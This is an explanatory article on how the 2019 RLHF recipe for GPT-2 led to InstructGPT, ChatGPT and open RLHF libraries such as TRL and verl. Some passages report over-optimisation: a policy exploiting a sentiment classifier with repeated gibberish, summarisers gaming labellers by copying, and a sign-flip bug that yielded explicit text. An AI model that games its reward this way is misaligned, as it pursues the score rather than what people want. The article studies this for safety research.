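# How Daniel Ziegler's 2019 RLHF recipe shaped InstructGPT and ChatGPT

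## What was the 2019 recipe, and how did it work?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a model to produce outputs that people prefer. People compare several outputs and choose the best, a separate network learns to predict their choices, and the model is then trained to produce outputs that this network scores highly. The method suits tasks that people can judge but cannot write down as a formula, such as being helpful in conversation. OpenAI used it to make InstructGPT and ChatGPT in 2022. In September 2019, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues had described trying it on GPT-2, OpenAI's language model at the time, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Their tasks included modest ones such as continuing a story cheerfully. In the OpenAI post announcing the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), they said their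 motive was safety. They wanted to bring such techniques closer to "machines talking to humans", which they thought was key to learning about human values.

Daniel Ziegler studied formal verification at MIT, worked on RLHF and GPT-3 at OpenAI for three years, and then moved to the research groups Redwood Research and METR, according to his METR staff profile, *Daniel Ziegler*. He and Nisan Stiennon contributed equally to the 2019 paper. Their co-authors were Jeffrey Wu, Tom Brown, Alec Radford, Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving.

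GPT-2 takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to possible actions, so a language model is a policy if writing a token counts as an action. The common way to adapt such a model was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which means training it further on good responses that people have written. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes its own responses, and training makes the ones that earn high rewards more likely.

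For summaries, researchers had mostly used ROUGE as the reward, which counts the word sequences a summary shares with a human-written one. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) compared ROUGE with human ratings of 2,500 news summaries and found that the two correlated only weakly, at about 0.3 for individual summaries. More than half of the summaries with good ROUGE scores did not get good human ratings.

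### What came from earlier work

The idea of learning the reward from comparisons came from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Christiano, Brown and Amodei worked on both that paper and the 2019 one. The 2017 team trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots without giving the agents the true reward. Instead, a contractor watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. The team fitted a reward network to these choices while the agent trained on the network's current scores. Each experiment with human judges took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time, and they judged less than 1% of what the agent did.

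Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, to turn choices into scores. In this model, the probability that a person prefers one clip to another depends on the difference between the clips' scores, much as the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts who will win.

The recipe also inherited a penalty for moving the model too far from its starting point. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, trained a network on existing melodies, then improved it with reinforcement learning on rules of music theory. They did not expect the rules to capture everything that makes a melody good, so they kept a fixed copy of the original network and penalised the new one for diverging from it. They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They did the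 same with a generator of drug-like molecules. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, applied the penalty to chatbots. Their reward came from the conversation itself, including the mood of the user's replies and how long the user kept chatting, so nobody had to give explicit ratings.

Ziegler and colleagues combined these parts and built both on a large pretrained language model. The policy and the reward model, which learns to score responses, both started as the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. I think the paper's novelty lies in the combination, since Jaques and colleagues had also started from pretrained networks.

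A reward model that starts from GPT-2 already encodes much about language, so the human labels only have to train it to predict which text people like.

Böhm and colleagues worked on the same problem at the same time. They also learned a reward from human judgements of text, using the same kind of comparison loss, and then optimised a summariser against it with reinforcement learning. But they used an existing set of 2,500 rated summaries, and because this was so little data, they froze their pretrained text encoder, BERT, and trained only a small network on top. Ziegler and colleagues collected tens of thousands of new labels and fine-tuned the whole language model. They described Böhm and colleagues' paper as the more detailed study of news summaries.

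### From four responses to a score

The procedure starts with a prompt, for instance a passage from a novel. GPT-2 writes four continuations, and a human labeller picks the best. Four options make better use of the labeller's time than two, because the labeller reads the prompt only once. In an earlier version, labellers gave ratings from 1 to 10, but good labellers used the scale differently from one another, and their scores drifted as the model changed.

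The reward model r reads the prompt and a response together and returns a single number. It is a copy of GPT-2 with a new, randomly initialised final layer. Training adjusts it so that the response the person chose, written y_b, gets a high score relative to the other three. Ziegler and colleagues print the loss without its minus sign, evidently a slip, since minimising their version would push the chosen response's score down. The form to minimise is

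$$\text{loss}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x,y_i)}}\right]$$

The fraction is the probability that the reward model assigns to the response the person chose. If all four responses score the same, that probability is one quarter and the loss is about 1.39. If the chosen response scores 1 point above the other three, the probability rises to 0.48 and the loss falls to 0.74. With two options instead of four, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry version that Christiano and colleagues used.

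The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would leave it unchanged. Ziegler and colleagues therefore shifted and rescaled the scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on responses from the original model. They needed a consistent scale because the next step subtracts a penalty from the score, and a penalty of a given size would have little effect if scores differed by hundreds.

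Ziegler and his colleagues trained the reward model on each label only once, to avoid overfitting to so few labels. They also tried to have the policy and the reward model share one network, which would have saved computation. They could not make this work because they had at most 60,000 labels for the reward model, compared with two million training episodes for the policy.

### Training the policy, and the penalty for drifting

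The policy π also starts as a copy of the original model, and another copy stays frozen as the reference model ρ. The policy then trains with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy. In the style tasks, the policy generates responses to 1,024 prompts at a time. A network called the value function predicts the reward still to come. PPO makes tokens more probable if they lead to more reward than predicted, and less probable if they lead to less.

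PPO's limit applies to each update, so many small updates could still carry the policy a long way from GPT-2. The KL penalty deals with that. The policy trains on the score minus a deduction:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

The logarithm is positive when a response is more probable under the policy than under the reference model. Its average over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence between the two, measured in nats. The coefficient β is the amount subtracted from the reward for each nat.

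Ziegler and colleagues give three purposes for the penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, rewarding the policy for keeping some variety in its responses. It also keeps the policy close to text that the reward model can score reliably, since the reward model was trained on GPT-2's writing and may be badly wrong about anything else. Finally, it helps define the style tasks, where the labellers judged only whether a continuation was happy or vivid, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic.

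Jaques and colleagues had split the penalty into two terms in their chatbot paper. The first, log ρ, rewards text to which the original model assigns high probability, and the second, −log π, rewards variety.

### A worked example

Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a close reproduction of OpenAI's released code, includes a small example with real GPT-2 probabilities. The prompt is "usually" and the three-token response is ", he would". After one update, the policy's log-probabilities differ slightly from the reference model's. Here β is 0.15 and the reward-model score is 0.4. The penalty applies to every token, but the score is added only at the last one.

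| Token | Log-probability under ρ | Log-probability under π | Difference | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| , | −3.3213 | −3.6528 | −0.3315 | 0.0497 |
| he | −4.9980 | −5.0406 | −0.0426 | 0.0064 |
| would | −3.8690 | −3.2339 | 0.6351 | 0.4 − 0.0953 = 0.3047 |
| Whole response | | | 0.2610 | 0.361 |

The differences add up to 0.261, so the penalty is 0.15 × 0.261, or about 0.039, and the total reward is about 0.361. The first two tokens earn a small bonus because the policy has made them less probable than before. That can happen on a single response, but the average over many responses cannot fall below zero. (Hugging Face prints the penalty without its minus sign; the figures here follow the formula in the 2019 paper.)

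### Adjusting β during training

Choosing β by hand had a drawback. Two runs with the same β and different random seeds could end up at quite different distances from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, including the style tasks with human labels, Ziegler and colleagues chose a target distance, K*, and let β vary to reach it. After each update they took the relative gap between the measured KL and the target, clipped it to lie between −0.2 and 0.2, and changed β by a tenth of the result:

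$$\beta_{\text{new}} = (1 + 0.1\,e)\,\beta_{\text{old}}, \quad \text{where } e = \operatorname{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)}{K^{*}} - 1,\ -0.2,\ 0.2\right)$$

Suppose the target is 6 nats and the measured KL is 9. The error is 50%, but the clip reduces it to 0.2, so β rises by 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%, from 0.15 to 0.153. A KL of 90 would also have raised β by 2%, so one odd batch can't change the penalty much. If the KL stayed that high, β would take about 35 updates to double. When the KL falls below target, β shrinks, which lets the policy move further from the original model.

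One variant of the original PPO algorithm already adjusted its penalty around a target by doubling or halving it, as Nathan Lambert points out in *Lecture 10* of his course on training language models. The 2019 controller also adjusts its penalty around a target, but in much smaller steps.

The target was 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 for positive sentiment. Over a 24-token continuation, 6 nats is a quarter of a nat per token, so the tokens the policy writes are, on average, about 1.3 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model.

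### The style experiments

The prompts were passages of 32 to 64 tokens from BookCorpus, a collection of books. GPT-2 had supervised fine-tuning on the same collection before the human feedback began. Depending on the task, labellers from Scale AI chose the most "positive and happy" continuation or the most "vividly descriptive" one.

People preferred the model trained with 5,000 comparisons to the untuned one 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness. Each figure comes from 1,024 passages and a majority vote of three labellers. Using 20,000 comparisons brought no clear gain. People preferred the 5,000-comparison model to the 20,000-comparison model 48% of the time for sentiment and 47% for descriptiveness.

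A more telling comparison was with a version of GPT-2 trained without human labels. Ziegler's team built a sentiment classifier from Amazon reviews and trained this version against its scores. In 77% of comparisons, people preferred the model trained on 5,000 quick human choices between passages of fiction. The classifier worked well on product reviews but was a worse guide to cheerful fiction, and the text it rewarded could sound like a review. One continuation of a scene from a novel ends, "I love that story. You should read it again."

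These percentages need careful interpretation because the labellers who judged the models came from the same pool as those who had trained them. Ziegler and his colleagues called this sort of evaluation "perilous", since a model may have learned the labellers' quirks. The labels were also noisy. On sentiment, two labellers picked the same best response out of four only 38% of the time, compared with 25% by chance and 62% for two of the paper's authors. The paper gave no error bars because the team could not estimate how much the results would vary between training runs. Still, noise can't easily explain a preference of nearly nine to one.

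All of these models used offline data collection, in which people label only the original model's outputs, before the policy starts training. Ziegler's team also tried online collection, in which people keep labelling the policy's latest outputs and the reward model is retrained on the new labels. The two methods performed about equally well on the style tasks. Online collection seemed to matter more for summarisation, the paper's harder task, but it was so awkward to run that the team planned to switch to batched collection, with large rounds of labelling between training runs.

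### Without the penalty, and with the signs reversed

To show what the KL penalty does, Ziegler and colleagues removed it and trained GPT-2 against the review classifier alone. The model then continued three different passages with the same text: "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier rated it 99.97% positive. This is a clear example of over-optimisation, in which training keeps raising a score after people stop finding the outputs better.

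They then put back a bonus for variety, but nothing to keep the policy close to the reference model. The output varied a little more but was still gibberish. Of the two parts that Jaques and colleagues had described, variety alone was not enough, and training also had to keep the policy close to ordinary language.

A bug during the project also showed how the KL penalty kept the text natural. A code change had flipped the sign of the reward. That would usually produce incoherent text, presumably because flipping the whole reward also turns the penalty into a bonus for drifting. But the same bug flipped the sign of the KL penalty as well, so the penalty still kept the policy close to natural language while the policy was trained toward the lowest scores.

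In one run, a bug reversed the sign of the reward, so the model was trained to produce text that labellers would rate poorly. The labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model learned to write only that, fluently, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after it had finished. They suggested letting any labeller stop a run that was going wrong, much as Toyota's Andon cord lets a factory worker stop the production line.

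## What did OpenAI keep and change on the way to InstructGPT and ChatGPT?

The style tasks were the easier half of the 2019 paper. Ziegler and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and Reddit posts that came with the poster's own "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") summary. They collected up to 60,000 labels for each dataset during training. The headline results looked strong, with labellers preferring the model's summary to the human-written one 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news.

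But the models had mostly learned to copy. They lifted whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. The Reddit model was somewhat selective, starting its summary with the post's first three words 28% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when the post opened with something like "hi" or "so". This is only weak evidence that the reward model had learned what matters in a post, since untuned GPT-2 skipped such openings too. Labellers slightly preferred the source's first three sentences to the models' summaries, by 55% to 45% on Reddit and 60% to 40% on news.

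The model copied partly because copying is an easy way to be accurate. The instructions told labellers to penalise made-up information but didn't mention copying. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset themselves, they found that 26 of the copying model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on human-written summaries.

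Ziegler's team didn't think accuracy could explain why labellers liked copied sentences so much more than summaries that people had written. They suspected a shortcut: a labeller can check very quickly whether a summary copies the source, so those who mainly checked for copying could work fast. The labels were certainly far from the researchers' own judgements. On Reddit posts, a researcher and a labeller chose the same summary out of four only 38% of the time, where chance would give 25%. Two researchers agreed 61% of the time. (The paper's main text gives 46% for researchers and labellers, but its appendix table, which includes error margins, gives 38% and lists 46% as the agreement between labellers.)

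Online collection made this hard to fix. Labels had to come back quickly because training was waiting for them, and by the time Scale AI identified a poor labeller, the reward model might already have trained on that person's answers. Yet online collection also seemed to help. Labellers preferred the online models to offline ones trained on the same number of labels in about 65% of comparisons. The planned switch to batched collection was a compromise. The reward model would stay fixed while the policy trained, and each round of labelling could take longer, leaving time to check the labels.

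The 2019 team had also tried supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, as OpenAI later did. The version fine-tuned first on human-written summaries copied far less, 6% of the time on Reddit and 30% on news, and had the best ROUGE scores. But labellers preferred the copying model to it 80% of the time on Reddit and 74% on news, so the flawed labels counted against starting with supervised fine-tuning.

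### Better labels in 2020

A year later, for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues collected human feedback in batches, as planned in the 2019 paper. Six of the nine authors had worked on that earlier paper, including Ziegler. He was one of the 2020 paper's four main contributors, who were listed in random order. Christiano led the team.

The biggest change was in how OpenAI worked with labellers. It recruited them through Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge, trained them on examples that its researchers had already judged, and kept only those who agreed with the researchers often enough. The researchers answered labellers' questions in a shared chat room and sometimes discussed disagreements with them on video calls. Before seeing a post, each labeller wrote down what the summaries of it seemed to mean, which helped expose ambiguous wording. OpenAI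 paid by the hour, so labellers earned nothing extra by rushing through comparisons.

Labellers now chose between two summaries instead of four, and they agreed with researchers 77% of the time. That isn't directly comparable with the 38% from 2019, because chance agreement is 50% with two options and 25% with four. A rough correction is to rescale the figures so that chance is 0% and perfect agreement is 100%. On that scale, agreement between labellers and researchers rose from 17% in 2019 to 54% in 2020, while agreement between pairs of researchers went from 48% to 46%. By this measure, the researchers found the task about as ambiguous as before, but the labellers now judged summaries much more as the researchers did. The 77% comes from one subset of the data, and the estimate for the whole training set was 73%, still a large improvement.

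The 2020 dataset has 64,832 comparisons, about as many labels as the largest 2019 runs used. But the team also switched to GPT-3-style models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, and started the policy from a model already fine-tuned on Reddit summaries with supervised learning, so the results can't show how much of the improvement came from better labels.

In 2019 the policy and the value function shared a network. Stiennon and his colleagues tested the effect of giving the value function its own network, and the policy reached higher rewards. Their explanation is that when the two share weights, early updates to the value function damage the language model. The separate network needed more memory, but it could start as a copy of the reward model, which had already been trained to predict which summaries people prefer.

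People preferred summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger with only supervised fine-tuning, the figure was 43%. Some of the advantage came from the feedback-trained models writing longer summaries. Even after a correction for length, people preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time. That model also copied slightly less than its supervised counterpart, as measured by overlapping word pairs, so the copying problem of 2019 had not returned.

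Stiennon and colleagues also found that the 2019 labellers had been partly right to prefer copied sentences. On news, the new and better-trained labellers still preferred the first three sentences of an article to the human-written summary. The researchers examined 20 cases where this preference was strong and mostly agreed with it. Thirteen of the human-written summaries left out a key point, often because their writers assumed that readers had seen the headline, and ten contained information that wasn't in the article. On Reddit, copying did poorly with the new labellers, whereas the 2019 labellers had preferred the first three sentences to the human-written summary 97% of the time. The 2020 team had filtered out many poor Reddit summaries, which may account for some of the reversal.

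Stiennon's team also measured over-optimisation more carefully than the 2019 paper, which had shown what happens with no KL penalty at all. They trained several policies against one reward model, varying the weight β on the KL penalty, and asked labellers to compare each policy's summaries with human-written ones. As the policies moved further from their starting point, the summaries first improved and then got worse, while the reward model's scores kept rising.

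Small changes in β greatly changed how far the policy moved from the reference model. The policy ended 3.8 nats away with β at 0.10, 9.4 nats away at 0.07, and 19 nats away at 0.05. The final models used 0.05.

### From summaries to instructions

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to almost anything OpenAI's customers might ask for, producing InstructGPT. They write that their methodology "follows that of" Ziegler et al. (2019) and Stiennon et al. (2020), but they cite only the 2020 paper for details of the PPO set-up and the KL penalty. Jeffrey Wu and Paul Christiano co-wrote all three papers, but Ziegler and Stiennon did not co-write the InstructGPT paper.

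Most of the prompts came from people trying earlier InstructGPT models on OpenAI's website. Only 4% of the prompts were for summarisation, while 46% were requests to write something, such as a story. About 40 contractors wrote example responses for supervised fine-tuning and ranked the models' outputs. The fine-tuning set had about 13,000 prompts and the reward model's set had 33,000. OpenAI then trained the policy on 31,000 prompts that needed no human labels.

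The table compares the main settings in the three papers.

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 (InstructGPT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | GPT-2, 774 million parameters | GPT-3 style, 1.3 and 6.7 billion | GPT-3, 1.3, 6 and 175 billion |
| Policy's starting point | Pretrained model, fine-tuned on books for the style tasks; supervised start also tried for summaries | SFT on Reddit summaries | SFT on contractors' responses, with 10% pretraining data mixed in |
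| Label format | Best of four | Better of two | Ranking of four to nine |
| Value function | Shares a network with the policy | Separate, starts as the reward model | Separate, starts as the reward model |
| β | Adjusted to a KL target for the style tasks; fixed at 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit | Fixed at 0.05 | Fixed at 0.02 |
| PPO passes over each batch | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| PPO episodes | 2 million | 1 million | 256,000 |
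| Extra loss term | None | None | Pretraining loss, weight 27.8 |

Ziegler's team had already used a fixed β for summaries. The fall in β from 0.1 to 0.02 doesn't mean the penalty became five times weaker, because the papers used different reward scales. The 2019 team rescaled the reward to have a variance of 1, while the later teams only shifted its average. The penalty also adds up over every token, and InstructGPT could write up to 1,000 tokens, compared with 24 in the style tasks.

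OpenAI sharply reduced the amount of reinforcement learning. Multiplying the number of episodes by the number of training passes over each one gives 8 million uses of a response in 2019, 4 million in 2020 and 256,000 in 2022. Starting from a better model may have reduced the amount of PPO training needed, though none of the papers tests this.

#### Ranking four to nine responses

Choosing the best of four responses only shows that the winner beat the other three. Ranking all four gives six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36.

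When a labeller ranks nine responses, each response appears in eight comparison pairs. Ouyang's team first shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, so the reward model trained on the same responses repeatedly and overfitted after a single pass through the data. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together, scoring each response once and averaging the loss over the pairs.

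#### Keeping GPT-3's other abilities

Reinforcement learning made GPT-3 worse at some tasks. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, the largest model's score fell from 69.8 to 52.0 when the prompt included examples. On DROP, which requires reasoning about numbers in a passage, it fell from 35.3 to 27.8. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax", a loss of ability that could discourage developers from aligning their models.

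Their remedy, which they call PPO-ptx, mixes ordinary language-model training into PPO. The policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log \pi(z)\right]$$

The first part is the earlier reward with its KL penalty, but the reference model is now the supervised model, π^SFT. The second part also rewards the policy for predicting z, a passage from GPT-3's original training data. Its weight, γ, is 27.8. With this term, the SQuAD score recovered to 69.9 and the DROP score to 33.3, while labellers liked the responses about as much as before.

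A stronger KL penalty was not an adequate substitute. On the smallest model, the team raised β to 2, a hundred times its usual value, and used the original GPT model as the reference. The two test scores still didn't fully recover, and the reward dropped a lot. A likely reason is that the penalty applies only to the policy's responses to customers' prompts, so it does little to preserve abilities those prompts rarely require.

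But the KL penalty from the 2019 recipe was still necessary. In a separate test with the pretraining term in place, the team varied the penalty's coefficient, β, and asked people to rate the responses. Values of 0 and 2 both gave poor results, and the best values were around 0.01 and 0.02.

#### How people rated InstructGPT

Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good responses. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

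A test against supervised fine-tuning gives better evidence of the value of human comparisons and reinforcement learning. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to a supervised model of the same size 73% of the time. The two models' supervised training also differed slightly, so the test doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the later stages.

Ziegler's team had worried about judging a model with the same pool of people who trained it. Ouyang's team therefore hired a second group who had produced no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first. The model had therefore probably not just learned the first group's quirks. The same companies supplied both groups, though, so the result doesn't show that the wider public would agree.

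InstructGPT also made up information less often than GPT-3 on tasks where the answer should come only from the supplied text (21% of the time, compared with 41%). It did no better on two tests of social bias. The final training run for the largest model used less than 2% of the computing power needed to pretrain GPT-3.

### What OpenAI disclosed about ChatGPT

OpenAI (2022) announced ChatGPT that November in a short web post instead of a technical paper. The company wrote that it had trained ChatGPT with RLHF, "using the same methods as InstructGPT", with slight differences in how it collected data. It started from a model in the GPT-3.5 series that had finished training in early 2022.

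The differences came from the conversational format. For supervised fine-tuning, human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and could draw on suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, converted into dialogue. For comparisons, OpenAI took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, generated several alternatives, and had trainers rank them. It trained reward models on the rankings, used PPO to fine-tune the chatbot, and repeated the process several times. These rounds resemble the batched data collection Ziegler's team proposed in 2019.

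ChatGPT's long-windedness also had a precedent in the earlier work. OpenAI attributed it partly to trainers who preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive, and partly to over-optimisation, for which it cited the 2020 summarisation paper. In that paper, Stiennon's team found that their reward models were biased towards longer summaries. When a person improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model gave the shorter version a higher score less than two-thirds of the time, while other people preferred it about three-quarters of the time.

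The post does not cite the 2019 paper, and its acknowledgements include Long Ouyang, Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike from the InstructGPT team but not Ziegler, Wu or Christiano.

A model labeled "GPT-3.5" or "InstructGPT" wasn't necessarily trained with PPO. According to Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, which cites OpenAI's model index for researchers, OpenAI trained text-davinci-003 with PPO against a reward model. It trained the earlier text-davinci-002 only by supervised fine-tuning, on human-written responses and on model outputs that people rated highly. Both models belonged to the GPT-3.5 series, and OpenAI counted text-davinci-002 as an InstructGPT model. For ChatGPT, the direct evidence of PPO training is OpenAI's description of it in the announcement.

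That description leaves out nearly every setting in the table above. OpenAI did not give ChatGPT's size, the number of conversations and rankings, the value of β, or the number of PPO episodes, or say whether it kept the pretraining term or a separate value function. "The same methods" suggests that these choices resembled InstructGPT's, but doesn't confirm any of them. The announcement also doesn't compare ChatGPT before and after PPO. For InstructGPT, such a comparison showed a 73% preference for the final model over its supervised counterpart.

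## How did the 2019 code spread into open RLHF libraries?

OpenAI released code with the 2019 paper in a repository called lm-human-preferences. The code could train a reward model and fine-tune GPT-2 against it, but it supported only offline data collection and the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. The paper's main results came from the 774-million-parameter version. Ziegler and colleagues also released fine-tuned copies of the small model and some of their human labels.

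Those labels compared text written by the larger model. Anyone who used them with the public code therefore trained a reward model on one model's writing and used it to score another's. The 2019 team had warned that a reward model may be unreliable on unfamiliar text.

According to the README, copied on Ecosyste.ms' *lm-human-preferences* page, the repository has no code for collecting new labels, and OpenAI had tested training on machines with eight Nvidia V100 data-centre chips. OpenAI has since archived the repository and, after moving the accompanying files from Google's cloud to Microsoft's, warned that the code might no longer work.

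Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who had already used GPT-2 to generate poetry and music, was an early outside user of the 2019 code. For *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* (2019), Branwen trained the small GPT-2 model on tunes written as text, rated pairs of its outputs, and repeated the cycle. Branwen reported that the quality of the music did not improve, perhaps because there were too few ratings.

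### TRL starts with a classifier

The code could also be useful without human labellers. In controlled tests on the 124-million-parameter model, Ziegler's team had simulated the labellers' choices by always picking the continuation that a sentiment classifier scored highest. With 20,000 to 60,000 of these simulated choices, the policy did nearly as well as one trained directly on the classifier's scores.

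TRL (Transformer Reinforcement Learning), now a Hugging Face library, began with a similar task. Its early examples trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the reward. TRL therefore first spread the reinforcement learning half of the 2019 recipe, without a reward model trained on human comparisons.

von Werra, Belkada and colleagues (2020), in *TRL*, write that their PPO implementation "largely follows the structure introduced in the paper" by Ziegler's team, and they link to both the paper and OpenAI's code. OpenAI had written its code in TensorFlow, while TRL uses PyTorch, a different machine-learning framework. Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023), in *trlX*, accordingly call TRL a re-implementation of the 2019 work.

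### A clue in the KL controller

The controller that adjusts β, the strength of the KL penalty, helps to show which libraries drew on the code. In the paper, each update changes β by a tenth of the clipped error *e*. The released code uses a slightly different rule:

$$\beta_{\text{new}} = \left(1 + e\,\frac{n}{H}\right)\beta_{\text{old}}$$

Here *n* is the number of responses in the batch and *H*, which the code calls the horizon, is 10,000. With the paper's batches of 1,024 responses, *n/H* is about 0.1, so the two rules agree. With a batch of 256, the largest change per update falls from about 2% to 0.5%. The code's rule therefore adjusts β at roughly the same rate per response, whatever the batch size.

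The paper's formula has no horizon, so a library that uses one probably got it from OpenAI's code, either directly or through another library. An early version of Hugging Face's TRL had adaptive control on by default, with a target of 6 nats and a horizon of 10,000, according to its *Trainer* documentation. OpenAI's code uses the same values for descriptive writing. OpenAI's 2020 summarisation code also heavily influenced the trainer, according to the same documentation.

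TorchRL, PyTorch's reinforcement learning library, is the clearest case of a port. It cites the 2019 paper as the reference for its controller and the file train_policy.py in lm-human-preferences as the source.

verl, a framework for training very large models, has a controller with a horizon too, and a comment in the code cites the 2019 paper. So does LightRFT, according to OpenDILab's *Source code for lightrft.trainer.kl_controller*. Neither comment says whether the code came from OpenAI or from an intermediate library such as TRL. By contrast, RL4LMs, a library from 2022, multiplies the error by a fixed 0.1 and has no horizon, which suggests that its developers worked from the paper's formula.

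These controllers are only a few lines long, so they show where one component came from, but not that a whole library is based on OpenAI's code. Developers can also keep the component without using it much. In verl, for example, users can choose between a fixed β and an adaptive one.

The trlX library, from the research group CarperAI, has a closer link to the 2020 work. Havrilla and colleagues focus on the three stages that Stiennon's team used for summarisation: collecting human preferences, training a reward model to predict them, and training a policy to score highly on that model. The library's README, *Transformer Reinforcement Learning X*, describes the framework as "designed from the ground up" for fine-tuning large language models. Weights & Biases' tutorial for the library, *Implementing RLHF*, still traces the use of RLHF on language to the 2019 paper.

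PPO needs a policy, a reference model and a reward model in memory. This was barely a problem with a 124-million-parameter model, but CarperAI's trlX supports models of 70 billion parameters or more. One way to save memory is to freeze the policy's lower layers and share them with the reference model. In tests on a sentiment task, this saved nearly half the memory on larger models, which still reached the maximum reward. The team could freeze about half of a model's layers before the reward suffered. Freezing layers also kept the policy closer to the original, so in some cases the team could drop the KL penalty.

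OpenRLHF, another framework for large models, also offers PPO, according to a comparison of libraries in Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026). Sharing an algorithm isn't evidence that OpenRLHF's developers used the 2019 code.

### Rebuilding the style experiments in 2023

For a 2023 Hugging Face post, Shengyi Huang, Tianlin Liu and Leandro von Werra tested how well the 2019 code could be reproduced. They wrote a new version and compared it with OpenAI's on the two style tasks. The learning curves, which show how the reward changes during training, were nearly identical. They later presented the work, with versions in PyTorch and JAX, at the machine-learning conference ICLR.

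The original code was hard to run. It ran out of memory on eight 16 GB V100 GPUs, and its old version of TensorFlow didn't work on the newer A100s. It needed eight 32 GB V100s, which the team could rent only from Amazon, at about $31 an hour. Some of OpenAI's training text had also been lost or corrupted, so the team used similar datasets instead. The matching curves therefore show that the new code behaves like the old code on the same substitute data, but they don't independently confirm how often people preferred the 2019 models.

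Huang's team also listed details that are easy to miss in the paper, including a hand-written rule in the style tasks. If a continuation had no full stop between its 16th and 24th tokens, the code ignored the reward model and gave it a score of −1. OpenAI wanted continuations to end roughly where a sentence ended so that people could judge them more easily. The original model's scores had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a score of −1 was about one standard deviation below its average.

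Another detail is reward whitening, which rescales the rewards in each minibatch, the group of responses used for one update. The code subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation and then adds the mean back:

$$r' = \frac{r-\mu}{\sigma} + \mu$$

For example, nine rewards evenly spaced from 1.2 to 2.0 have a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.26. Whitening keeps the mean at 1.6 but moves the lowest reward to 0.05 and the highest to 3.15. These rewards already include the KL penalty, so whitening scales the penalty and the score together. The code then whitens the advantages, which measure how much better a response did than the value function predicted, and this time it shifts the mean to zero.

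### Why PyTorch took larger steps

The most surprising difference came from Adam, the optimiser that turns gradients into changes to the model's weights. Adam divides each step by an estimate of the size of recent gradients plus a small constant, ε, which keeps the step from becoming enormous when the gradients are tiny.

TensorFlow and PyTorch both let the user set ε, but they use it differently. In TensorFlow's formula, the constant stays the same throughout training. PyTorch's formula is equivalent to replacing it with

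$$\varepsilon\sqrt{1-0.999^{\,t}}$$

where *t* counts the updates and 0.999 is Adam's usual setting. At the first update this is about 32 times smaller than ε. By the thousandth it has risen to about 80% of ε. A smaller divisor means a larger step, so PyTorch changes the model more aggressively at the start, when it has seen very little data.

Huang and his colleagues fed the same recorded prompts, responses and rewards to both versions. They also tested a PyTorch version of Adam rewritten to use TensorFlow's formula. The table shows how much the policy had changed after two epochs.

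| | TensorFlow Adam | PyTorch Adam | PyTorch with TensorFlow's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL from the starting policy | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
| Share of token updates that PPO clipped | 0.46% | 2.02% | 0.52% |
| Largest rise in a token's probability | 1.23 times | 1.81 times | 1.25 times |

The approximate KL was about six times larger with PyTorch's Adam. Changing the formula removed almost all of the difference, which is strong evidence that the optimiser caused it.

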